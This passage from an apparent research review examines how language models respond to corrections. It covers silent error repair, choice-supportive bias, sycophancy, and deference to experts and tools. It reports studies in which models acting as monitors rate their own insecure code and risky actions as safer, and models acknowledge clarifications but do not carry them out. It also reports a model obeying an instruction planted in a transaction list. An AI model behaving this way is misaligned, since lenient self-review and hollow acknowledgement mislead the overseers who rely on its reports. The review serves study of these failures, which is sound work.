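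Addressability also differs from Tsui's explanation of "Wait", which is that the model lacks only a first word that leads to a second thought. If models had no way to act on their own text, as the strong version of addressability holds, "Wait" should not have worked. That version therefore looks wrong unless "Wait" mostly produces silent repairs, and it is hard to see how a repair could be silent in the 1 + 1 example. A weaker version could still be right, in which models can rebut their own text but rarely do so unless something prompts them, such as an outside label.

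Chen and colleagues also used "Wait", but in the user's message, where it introduces the user's claim instead of the model's doubts. The user message did better without "Wait" in eight of the 12 combinations and worse in two.

An outside label should add little for reasoning models if training has already taught them to question their own steps. DeepSeek-R1 fits this prediction, since it named the error in all 57 trials, including those with only the audit request. But each condition had just 10 to 13 trials, and a label can't raise a rate that is already 100%. Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode is a partial exception. It named the error in 53.3% of baseline trials, and the memory entry raised that rate by 30 percentage points, so training a model to reason doesn't always close the gap between conditions.

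These results don't distinguish addressability from the training account, because both predict that training in self-correction should help. The two accounts aren't really rivals either, since Chen and colleagues trace the label effect to conversational training, much as Tsui does. They disagree more about what is missing: Tsui says it is a habit of starting to correct, while Chen and colleagues say it is a way of referring to one's own claims.

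### Naming an error and fixing an answer

The large gains were in how often the models named the error. Across the table's eight comparisons with the baseline, the change in correct final answers ranged from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 17, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Llama was most accurate with the tool message, where it almost never named the error.

Chen and colleagues reply that they set out to measure whether models name their errors. That is fair, but it narrows the claim from a failure to correct errors to a failure to mention them.

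The lack of a significant loss of accuracy, which the researchers also take as reassuring, is only mildly so, because the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 13-point drop with the memory entry runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. The researchers suggest that a model that commits to a replacement value sometimes locks in a wrong one, while a model that silently recalculates can start again.

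Silent repair is common in other experiments as well. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B and had it continue from there, without asking for an audit. On school-level arithmetic, the model ignored the error and reached the right answer in 94.5% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in 1.6%. It followed the planted error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the arithmetic cases, but in 40.9% of cases on a set of harder reasoning tasks. When a model can't solve a problem again from scratch, noticing the false step may matter much more for the final answer, and a label that draws attention to that step could also improve accuracy. The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't settle this, because their models could usually solve the problems again from scratch.

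*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After a planted arithmetic error, these models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while their visible reasoning stayed wrong, and they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 named every error, which suggests that asking for an audit matters, though the models aren't the same.

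Silent repair was much rarer when the reasoning models made the mistake themselves. In the ordinary runs by Phan and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning went wrong on 17.5% of the school-level problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. Chen and colleagues also used planted errors, so the high baseline accuracy they report probably overstates how often models silently fix real ones.

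Models can also fail in the opposite way, by acknowledging a correction and not carrying it out. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and clarified the requests a turn later. A model could acknowledge the clarification and still produce work shaped by its first interpretation, so an overseer who only counted acknowledgements would miss the failure. Traces of the first interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose, presumably because an early assumption about a program affects its whole structure.

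### Selection, noise and the missing true claims

Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which the models had already failed to correct the planted claim, so the baseline is low and leaves plenty of room for improvement. They acknowledge that their gains apply to such cases and don't show how common the problem is. To check that the low baseline wasn't due to chance, they repeated Qwen2.5-72B's baseline with some randomness and five different seeds. The model named the error in 16.0% of trials, almost exactly the original figure.

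A more serious gap is that the test included no true claims. Chen and colleagues admit this, but they think models are unlikely to reject true claims because they seldom adopted the false ones they saw under outside labels. That doesn't follow, because a model that distrusted all outside claims, including true ones, would also seldom adopt false ones. The default resistance to false outside claims also depends on the model's instructions, so it isn't guaranteed.

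The scoring adds some uncertainty. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed fully with a set of human labels, and a second judge agreed with it on 92.5% of 200 replies. But both judges had the same instructions, and Jia and Mu moved the share of silent repairs from 4.0% to 89.2% on the same set of continuations by rewording their instructions. The two judges used by Chen and colleagues also agreed least, at 82.5%, on Qwen2.5-72B's replies to arithmetic tasks, where nearly all the controls took place.

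Each of the 30 tasks is worth 3.3 percentage points. The main gains are far too large to be noise, but many of the smaller contrasts could be. Qwen2.5-72B's baseline was 16.7% in the main run and 30.0% in a later batch with the same settings, a difference of four tasks. In a smaller test with 15 tasks and some randomness, the gain from the memory entry was 29 points instead of 53.

The wording of the audit request also matters. The researchers tried five versions on Qwen2.5-72B, and the memory entry did better than the baseline in all of them, by 6.7 to 53.3 points. The average gain was 31 points, and the main experiments used the version with the largest. The version with the smallest gain asks the model to point out any wrong value "by name". Chen and colleagues argue that this wording supplies some of the addressability that the label would otherwise provide. That would explain why the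 baseline rose to 33.3%, but not why the rate with the memory entry fell from 70.0% to 40.0%.

The best label varies by model and task. The memory entry did best for most models on arithmetic, while a plain user message did best on the ordering puzzles. The researchers suggest that a label works when it suits the content, since a user might naturally say who stands to the left of whom but would be unlikely to state the result of a multiplication. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and GPT-4o doesn't fit it, because it gained slightly more on arithmetic from the user message than from the memory entry. Anyone who wants to use the effect would therefore need to test labels on each model and task.

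Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Qwen2.5-72B. For the last part of each prompt (the labelled claim and the audit request), they took 8,192 numbers from the model's final layer and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from them whether the model would name the error. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always predicting that the model would not name it. They say that the label did shift the numbers slightly, and that a proper search would need to examine each layer, which they lacked the hardware to do.

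The probe was probably too weak to count against them. A rule that predicts success for every memory entry and failure for everything else would have been right in 65.3% of the same 150 trials, and the word "memory" appeared in the text. A probe that misses a signal this plain can't rule out subtler ones. Other researchers, with better access to the models, have found such signals. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe that distinguished right from wrong reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence was almost the same whether its reasoning was right or wrong.

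Such a signal doesn't necessarily help the model. When Yuan and colleagues asked models to retry only the problems they had got wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. Phan and colleagues had more success when they shifted reasoning models' hidden states along a direction associated with silent repair. The share of errors the models detected in other solutions rose by about 5 points.

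## The view that models stand by their own earlier choices

Tsui, and Chen and colleagues, mostly tested models on false claims that the models had never made. An answer that a model chose itself may be harder to correct, because choosing an answer can raise confidence in it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias in people. If models have it too, a model will become more confident in an answer just because it already chose that answer in the conversation, however good it is at correcting errors in general.

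### The first answer, shown or hidden

The main test of this idea comes from a team at Google DeepMind and University College London. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a model which of two numbers was a city's latitude, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3. A second message then relayed advice from another language model and invited a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the message gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% (chance) to 100%. No adviser existed, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in 2026; the figures below are those of the 2025 preprint.)

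In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer in the assistant's turn. In the other half, the researchers replaced the answer letter with "xx". A model has no memory of an earlier turn beyond the text in its context, so this removed the model's access to its choice while the researchers kept a record of it, which is impossible with a human participant.

Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates rose to 39.2% with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it.

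A "change" in the hidden trials means only that the final answer differed from the recorded one. Some of these changes are noise, because the researchers sampled tokens with some randomness and the second prompt differed from the first. The averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of its hidden answers when it received no advice.

The researchers also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new facts about the city.

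Three other models behaved similarly, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model:

| Model | Reduction in changes when the answer is visible | Changes under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes under opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

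GPT-4o differed from the other models. With no advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and only 0.7% when they were visible, but once an adviser disagreed, seeing its own answer made hardly any difference. A fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was unaffected by the advice, so the researchers did not analyze it further.

The pattern extends beyond questions about latitudes. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on factual questions with four options, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether Gemma could see its answer. The same statistical model predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematical problems well.

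Newer models vary widely in how often they keep their first answer. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of conclusions that later information can overturn, includes conversations in which the right answer changes partway through. In those about rules that allow exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction 43% of the time and GPT-5-mini 2%. In those about properties that categories inherit from one another, GPT-5.1 did so only 5% of the time. These rates may also reflect a failure to follow the new information, so comparing shown and hidden answers is useful for separating the two explanations.

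### Copying, context and authorship

A model could stick to a visible answer by copying it, without reading the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always got right. In some trials they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of these trials, but abandoned its real answer in only 8.8% of the trials where it was shown that answer, so it must have been reading the question.

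This result rules out blind copying, but it is weaker evidence about harder questions. A model can easily tell which number is even without its earlier answer, but it might rely heavily on that answer when it is unsure of a latitude. The setting also matters. In Tsui's 1 + 1 example, the wrong answer was in an unfinished reply, and the model simply ended its turn. Here, a new user message explicitly offered a chance to change the answer, and the model usually took it.

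Another possibility is that models trust text in their context over what they recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. The facts were now in the context too, so the first answer no longer had that advantage. Gemma still changed 17.2% of its visible answers and 33.2% of its hidden ones, about the same gap as before.

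In the most important control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own.

But the new prompt changed the stated author of the first answer and also described the other model's accuracy to Gemma as "unknown", right before giving the adviser's exact accuracy. A model weighing its sources sensibly might discount the first answer for that reason alone.

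### Why the same models give way to objections

If models only stood by their choices, they would rarely yield to a user who objects. Kumaran and colleagues found that they also give opposing advice far too much weight, by comparing them with an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. Let p be the model's confidence in option B and r the accuracy of an adviser who chooses A. The observer's new confidence in B is

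P(B is correct | the adviser chooses A) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

Suppose the model is 80% confident in B, and the adviser, who is right 70% of the time, recommends A. B is correct and the adviser wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A is correct and the adviser right with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The observer's confidence in B falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so it keeps that answer.

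When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example, the ideal fall is 17 points, so a fall 2.58 times as large would be 43 points. That would leave 37% for B, and the model would switch to A. The average fall was 3.40 times the ideal for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 times for GPT-4o.

The confidence levels at which Gemma switched show the same thing without relying on an average ratio. According to the formula, an observer should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's own confidence. With a 70% accurate adviser, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 77% for one with 50% accuracy, whose advice was no better than a coin toss and should have made no difference.

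Advice that agreed with the model had almost exactly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.10. Kumaran and colleagues therefore find no confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to information that supports one's view. They take the difference between the ratios as evidence that models are specifically oversensitive to contradiction.

Part of that difference comes from the scale, because a confidence of 80% has much more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a model that is 80% confident counts the 70% adviser's opinion twice, whether the adviser agrees or disagrees. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence falls to 42% when it should fall to 63%, which is 2.2 times the ideal change. If the adviser agrees, its confidence rises to 96% when it should rise to 90%, which is only 1.5 times the ideal change. Gemma's two ratios are further apart than this, so some of the asymmetry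 is probably real, but the ratios exaggerate it.

The two biases can also hide each other by nearly cancelling out. Gemma still overweighted opposing advice when it could see its first answer, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing that answer. In the example, the advice would lower its confidence from 80% to about 46%, and the average boost of 21 points would then raise it to about 67%, close to the ideal 63%.

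In the experiment, the two errors offset each other to varying degrees. When the models could see their first answer and an adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence was only 9 points too high, and Gemma 3 27B's was almost exactly right. GPT-4o's was 25 points too low because seeing its answer raised its confidence less and disagreement lowered it more. A model can therefore seem to weigh an objection sensibly when its errors are only cancelling out. Hiding its first answer removes the boost in confidence but not the overreaction to disagreement.

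Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential. They add that deference can't be the full explanation, because a model that merely deferred to others would gain no confidence from seeing its own answer.

### Models that review their own work

Choosing between two latitudes doesn't involve much work. Khullar and colleagues studied models that write code or take an action and then judge what they have done. They use the term self-attribution bias for a tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that it is the model's own. Their experiments compare three formats:

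- In the baseline format, the work appears in a fresh context, normally without its author's name.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.
- In the previous-turn format, the work stands in an earlier assistant turn, and a new user message asks for a rating.

One test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The models wrote patches (changes to the code) and rated how likely these were to be correct. The researchers then ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

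They measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A model that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates working patches higher scores 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, where the model rated the patch in a new conversation. It was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format, where the patch was in the model's own turn. The ratings therefore put about 1, 11 and 8 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, respectively.

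The ratings got worse mainly because failing patches received higher scores. Working patches gained less, perhaps because their scores were already near the top of the scale. The extra leniency therefore went mostly to work that a reviewer should reject.

The baseline figure is surprisingly high. A model that only read a patch could judge whether it worked almost as accurately as running the tests. By contrast, models caught at most about one in ten of Tsui's natural errors, even in a user's message. The tasks differ, since a model can suspect that a patch is bad without knowing how to fix it. But if the baseline figure is right, the models already knew enough to judge their own patches, and the conversation format kept them from using some of that knowledge in their ratings.

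Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model produced these ratings. A figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, while the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor throughout. The main comparison probably holds either way, because the drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 and 0.92 comes from changing the format for self-written patches. The comparison with patches by another model, where AUROC was 0.99 in both assistant-turn formats, is less certain. If the caption is right, that comparison changed which model did the reviewing as well as whether the reviewer had written the patch.

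The paper is also inconsistent about which format is worse. It concludes that the effect is strongest in the same turn, which agrees with the AUROC figures, but the previous-turn format had larger effects on approving insecure code and judging essays. The results support a difference between the baseline and the two assistant-turn formats, but not a general ranking of those two.

#### Whose work it really is

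Better evidence on authorship comes from experiments in which ten models rated their own and each other's code. The gap between the baseline and previous-turn ratings was largest when a model rated its own code, and often close to zero for another model's code. If the assistant's turn simply made models rate more generously, the gap should have been similar whoever wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own answers. They warn that developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of supplied examples will often miss the problem.

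The effect could reverse with text the models hadn't written. In a test with such essays, seven of the ten models judged an essay to be more harmful, on average, when it seemed to be their own. But the models were mostly, not only, lenient about work they had generated, because some were also lenient about supplied actions in simulated computer use.

When a patch stayed in a user message and only its stated author changed, a model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Other experiments with labels found a clearer effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges rated text labelled as their own higher than text labelled as someone else's.

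Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated code for security risks did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias did weaken in some cases, but the researchers suggest this may be because a long stretch of reasoning makes the whole exchange look less like something the model would have written, rather than because the model thought more carefully.

Models showed the same leniency when judging risky actions, tending to give lower risk ratings to those that seemed to be their own. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it seemed to be their own. Some ratings fell from near the top of the risk scale to zero, and large drops were five to ten times as common as large increases. In an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models rated a risky action about 20% less risky after they had been made to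 take it.

### Whether commitment is an explanation

Saying that a model keeps its answer because it is committed to it explains little if the only evidence of commitment is that the model keeps its answer. In people, "commitment" refers to motives such as avoiding regret, which psychologists can study separately from the choice itself. For models, the word needs to refer to something similar that can be studied separately from the choice. Otherwise it only describes the results of Kumaran and colleagues and of Khullar and colleagues, and can't explain them.

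Kumaran and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. One is a drive for self-consistency. The other is that the model treats its visible earlier answer as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. If the model chose B earlier, it has no record of why, but something in its knowledge presumably favoured B, and that is worth taking into account.

If this account is right, a model will rely on its earlier answer when it knows little else and ignore it when the question is easy. The test with even numbers fits this prediction, as does research on anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences a later estimate. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B typically ignored the number when it knew the answer, but gave almost the same number when asked about an invented quantity. The paper notes that using the only information available may be rational.

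The evidence account can explain why confidence rises, but it can explain the size of the rise only if the model gives its earlier answer too much weight. Gemma 3 12B was right about 76% of the time. If it treated its earlier answer as a completely independent second opinion of the same quality, its confidence in a typical case should rise by about 15 points, to 91%. An answer drawn from the same knowledge is far from independent, so it justifies a smaller rise, but the measured rise was 21 points.

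The test in which the answer came from another model doesn't settle the matter, because the prompt changed both the author and what Gemma knew about the author's reliability. Still, on the evidence account, an answer from a model of similar size should have had some influence, and it had none. The adviser's opinion, by contrast, moved Gemma even when the adviser's accuracy was at chance. A better test would tell Gemma that the other model was right 76% of the time, or that Gemma's own first answer had been picked at random. If told its answer was random, a model that uses the answer as evidence should ignore it, whereas a model with a drive for consistency should still defend it.

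Khullar and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for the evidence account. Telling a model "You wrote this" gives it the same information about authorship as placing the patch in an assistant turn, probably more clearly, yet it had much less effect. Their multiple-choice tests could provide further evidence. Models raised their ratings of the options they had picked, though less consistently than with code. The tests included 1,000 questions that had no answer. On those questions, a model's choice is not evidence of what is true, so any bias that remained would have to come from something other than evidence.

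A third account is that models stand by their earlier answers because they learn to predict text, and in most text a speaker who has just said B goes on to speak as someone who believes B. This explanation requires neither a motive nor an inference about evidence. Khullar and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that training models to act as coherent agents can distort their judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about their study called the bias a successful simulation of a human frailty. This account fits the experiment in which Gemma was told that someone else had given the first answer, because one speaker's opinion is a poor guide to what another will say. It also explains why putting text in the model's own turn might matter more than stating who wrote it, since the model has to stay in character in its own turns. It doesn't obviously explain why models are so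 much more lenient about text they really wrote than about supplied text in the same position.

Familiarity might explain why models rate their own work more favourably. G. and Lindsey found that large models are less uncertain about their own wording, especially in the assistant's turn. If lower uncertainty makes a model rate a text more favourably, the bias should be strongest for the model's own work in an assistant turn, which is where Khullar and colleagues found it. Nobody has yet shown that the difference in uncertainty causes the difference in ratings. Another reader of the post asked whether the effect comes from having the work in the context twice or from the process that led up to it, and the comparisons between formats don't fully separate these explanations.

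Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that models' bias toward their own earlier choices grew when they perceived that they were in control. Commitment could explain this, but so could the fact that a free choice is better evidence of what a model knows than an imposed one.

### Looking for commitment inside the model

If commitment is a real mechanism, researchers should be able to find it in a model's internal state and change the model's behaviour by changing that state. Two studies from 2026 come close to doing this.

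Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities the model had assigned to the possible answers. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness no better than chance.

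Kumaran also trained probes on the internal state of Gemma 4 31B immediately after it answered, before it had been told that it would face a decision. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the model's state along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often it withheld its answers. So models have something like a readiness to stand by an answer, which researchers can measure before the model acts on it and which is partly separate from the evidence. But the models in this study always judged their own answers, so the study can't show whether they would be less ready to stand by the same answer from someone else.

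In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested whether a model's earlier answer affects its answer to a later question. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a related one, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions differed in one token, so any change in the second answer had to come from the first. Across 22 open-weight models, most of the effect depended on a single direction in each model's internal state. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most or all of it.

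This is a mechanism in the full sense, but it is doubtful that "commitment" describes it. In many models, the first answer pushed the second in the opposite direction more often than in the same one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the push was in the same direction on only 19% of question pairs. Some of these reversals are consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But for one version of Qwen3-4B, the push was in the same direction on 12% of pairs when the system prompt cast the model as a survey respondent, and on 81% when it cast the model as an assistant. The questions were the same, so the logical relations between them can't explain the difference.

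Removing the direction also changed some models' answers to single questions with no earlier answer in the context. In two small Qwen3 models, only 60% and 66% of these answers stayed the same, so the direction also seems to encode a general leaning towards yes or no. Armstrong always put the first answer in the model's own turn. Repeating the experiment with the "Yes" in a user's message would show whether the direction's effect depends on who gave that answer.

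## The view that models give way to whoever is speaking

When a model drops a correct answer because a user objects, the usual explanation is that training rewarded such sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the preference models trained to imitate their ratings, tend to prefer replies that agree with the user. A chat model trained to earn high ratings would therefore learn to agree even with users who are wrong.

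On this view, models give way to the user in particular because training taught them to seek the user's approval. Later experiments have tested this by varying who objects, how the objection is phrased and who will see the reply.

### The same argument as an objection and as an option

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked why models do this fairly well but give in so easily when a user disagrees with them. They collected eight models' answers, with step-by-step reasoning, to multiple-choice questions from five datasets. For each model, they selected between 328 and 594 questions on which another model had reached a different answer. The tested model had been right on about half of these questions, and the other model had been right on the rest.

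The model then saw the rival's argument in one of two conditions. In the follow-up condition, the model's original answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation, and the user then presented the rival's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the judging condition, a single message contained the question and both answers, and the model had to choose the more accurate one.

Kim and Khashabi use F_c for the share of mistaken corrections that a model accepts and F_i for the share of valid corrections that it accepts. The subscripts indicate whether the model's original answer was correct (c) or incorrect (i).

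| Model | Mistaken corrections accepted, follow-up | Mistaken corrections accepted, judging | Valid corrections accepted, follow-up | Valid corrections accepted, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
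| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the rival's answer more often when it came as a user's follow-up, although DeepSeek-V3's difference could be due to chance. The eighth, GPT-4o-mini, accepted it less often.

Commitment to an earlier choice predicts GPT-4o-mini's behaviour but not that of the other seven models. The judging condition takes the original answer out of the assistant's turn, which should make it easier to abandon, as it was when Kumaran and colleagues hid a model's first answer. In most models, something about the follow-up outweighed this effect. It may have been deference to the user, but a follow-up, unlike two answers shown side by side, also hints that the first answer was unsatisfactory, because people rarely reopen a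 question when they are happy with the answer.

#### Reasons and blunt assertions

Models were easier to persuade when the user gave more reasons. On average, they accepted the rival's answer 56.1% of the time when they saw its full reasoning, 43.3% when half of the reasoning was cut, and 24.1% when they saw only the answer. Acceptance of valid and mistaken corrections rose together. The quality of the reasoning mattered too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale, the rival's argument was on average 0.89 points better where the model had switched and 2.58 points worse where it hadn't.

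The most persuasive message contained no reasons. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", models switched answers 84.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for "Are you sure? I think the answer is C". Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual, assertive language.

But the formal and blunt messages also differ in content. The formal one includes a request to assess the proposed answer and consider the model's own earlier analysis. "The answer should be C" includes no such request, and a model could easily read it as an instruction. The label "Instruction:" had a similar effect in the experiment by Zhu, Li and Liu.

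Kim and Khashabi rank the conditions by F_i − F_c. Judging scores highest, at 24.6 points, and the formal message with only an answer scores lowest, at 15.2. But this ranking suits a test in which half of the original answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, someone challenges every answer, and the average acceptance rates stay the same. The model would then lose a net 14 right answers under judging, 23 under the full argument from a user, and 42 under "The answer should be C". It would lose only 7 under the formal message, which ranked last, because models mostly ignore it. Judging does better than the same argument from a user in both cases.

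### Which speakers carry weight

In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (2026), Pan and colleagues directly measured whether models favour the user's claims or the assistant's. In their test conversations, the user and the assistant make conflicting claims, and the model's later answer shows which one it follows. They tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models. The commercial models favoured the user's claims to varying degrees. Among the open-weight models, those with ordinary instruction tuning had a marked bias toward the user, and reasoning models had only a weak one.

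In their fine-tuning experiments, training on human preferences increased the bias toward the user, as the usual account of sycophancy predicts, while training on reasoning traces reduced it. Tsui found that training on reasoning traces also shrinks the self-correction blind spot. Together, these results suggest that such training makes models rely less on who made a claim, though this reading is tentative because the two studies used different models and tests.

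A model that favors the user over the assistant may still favor other sources over the user. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that most of the 27 models tested relied more on claims in documents than on claims by users, and that post-training strengthened this preference.

#### Third parties, references and tools

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The researchers then added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model judged most plausible, and varied only the claim's source.

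The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it was the user's own belief than when it came from a neutral third party. They followed it much more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or several sources that agreed. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive. For most models, a user's report that the tool had returned the answer worked nearly as well as a real tool message. Whether models accepted a correction depended mostly on the kind of evidence, and only partly on the role of the message that delivered it.

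#### Experts and other AI agents

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested whether models give way more often when the assistant disagreeing with them is described as a specialist. A model answers a yes-or-no question about medicine, science or law from an excerpt that contains the evidence. It is then told that either "another assistant" or an assistant specialised in the subject disagrees, but is given no reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when "another assistant" disagreed and 16.9% when a specialist did.

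Across 1,989 questions, the specialist label made GPT-4o-mini change its answer 6.9 percentage points more often and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Going by these two figures, about seven in eight of the additional changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Most of the answers were right to begin with, so this is roughly the share we would expect if the label made the model change right and wrong answers equally often. But the label made Claude Sonnet 4 change its answers more often with no clear effect on accuracy, and it made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly less likely to change its answers and more accurate.

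In the strictest comparison, the anonymous assistant and the specialist assistant gave the same two-sentence argument, and only the description of the source differed. The specialist label made three commercial models side against their original answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the combined effect was 2.0 points. Because the requests left out the model's earlier answer, the comparison measures how a title affects a model's decision but doesn't test how it affects the model's defence of an answer it has already given.

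Models follow human experts more than they follow other models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave models opposite advice from a human and another language model, then looked at cases where the tested model changed its answer. Calling the human an expert instead of a friend multiplied the odds that the model sided with the human by 14.45. A model that sided with a friend half the time would side with an expert about 94% of the time. Models moved toward experts who were wrong and away from friends who were right.

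When several models debate a question, they also tend to give way to one another. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) compares how readily each agent conforms to its peers with how stubbornly it keeps its own answer, across four models and three benchmarks. Conformity was usually stronger, though Mistral-7B was more stubborn than conformist on school-level arithmetic. The paper proposes anonymising the debate so that an agent can't distinguish its own answers from its peers'. That should weaken both biases, because both depend on this distinction.

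#### Trust as an internal state

Models may also form a general estimate of how far to trust someone. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) define trust as acting on a claim that the model can't verify. They base it on three properties that organisational researchers use for trust between people: ability, good intentions and integrity. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies to the same request, one that relies on what the user said and one that doesn't. From these they learned a change to the model's internal state that makes it more likely to rely on what the user said.

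In all six models tested, pushing the state one way made replies more trusting, and pushing it the other way made them less trusting. The researchers had trained the change on user messages, but it also affected how much the models trusted the output of tools. In one test, a list of bank transactions contained a planted instruction to send money to a stranger. Qwen3.5-27B obeyed the instruction when the researchers raised its trust and ignored the instruction when they lowered it. Whatever they changed is therefore broader than a wish to please the user. They add that such experiments can't establish that trust has a single direction distinct from those of related traits.

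### Models that resist correct information

*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often fail to make full use of even correct feedback, so correcting them is harder than it would be if they simply gave way to whoever spoke last. In these experiments, one model attempts a problem, another writes feedback on the attempt, and the first tries again. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly. The study ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not identify the cause.

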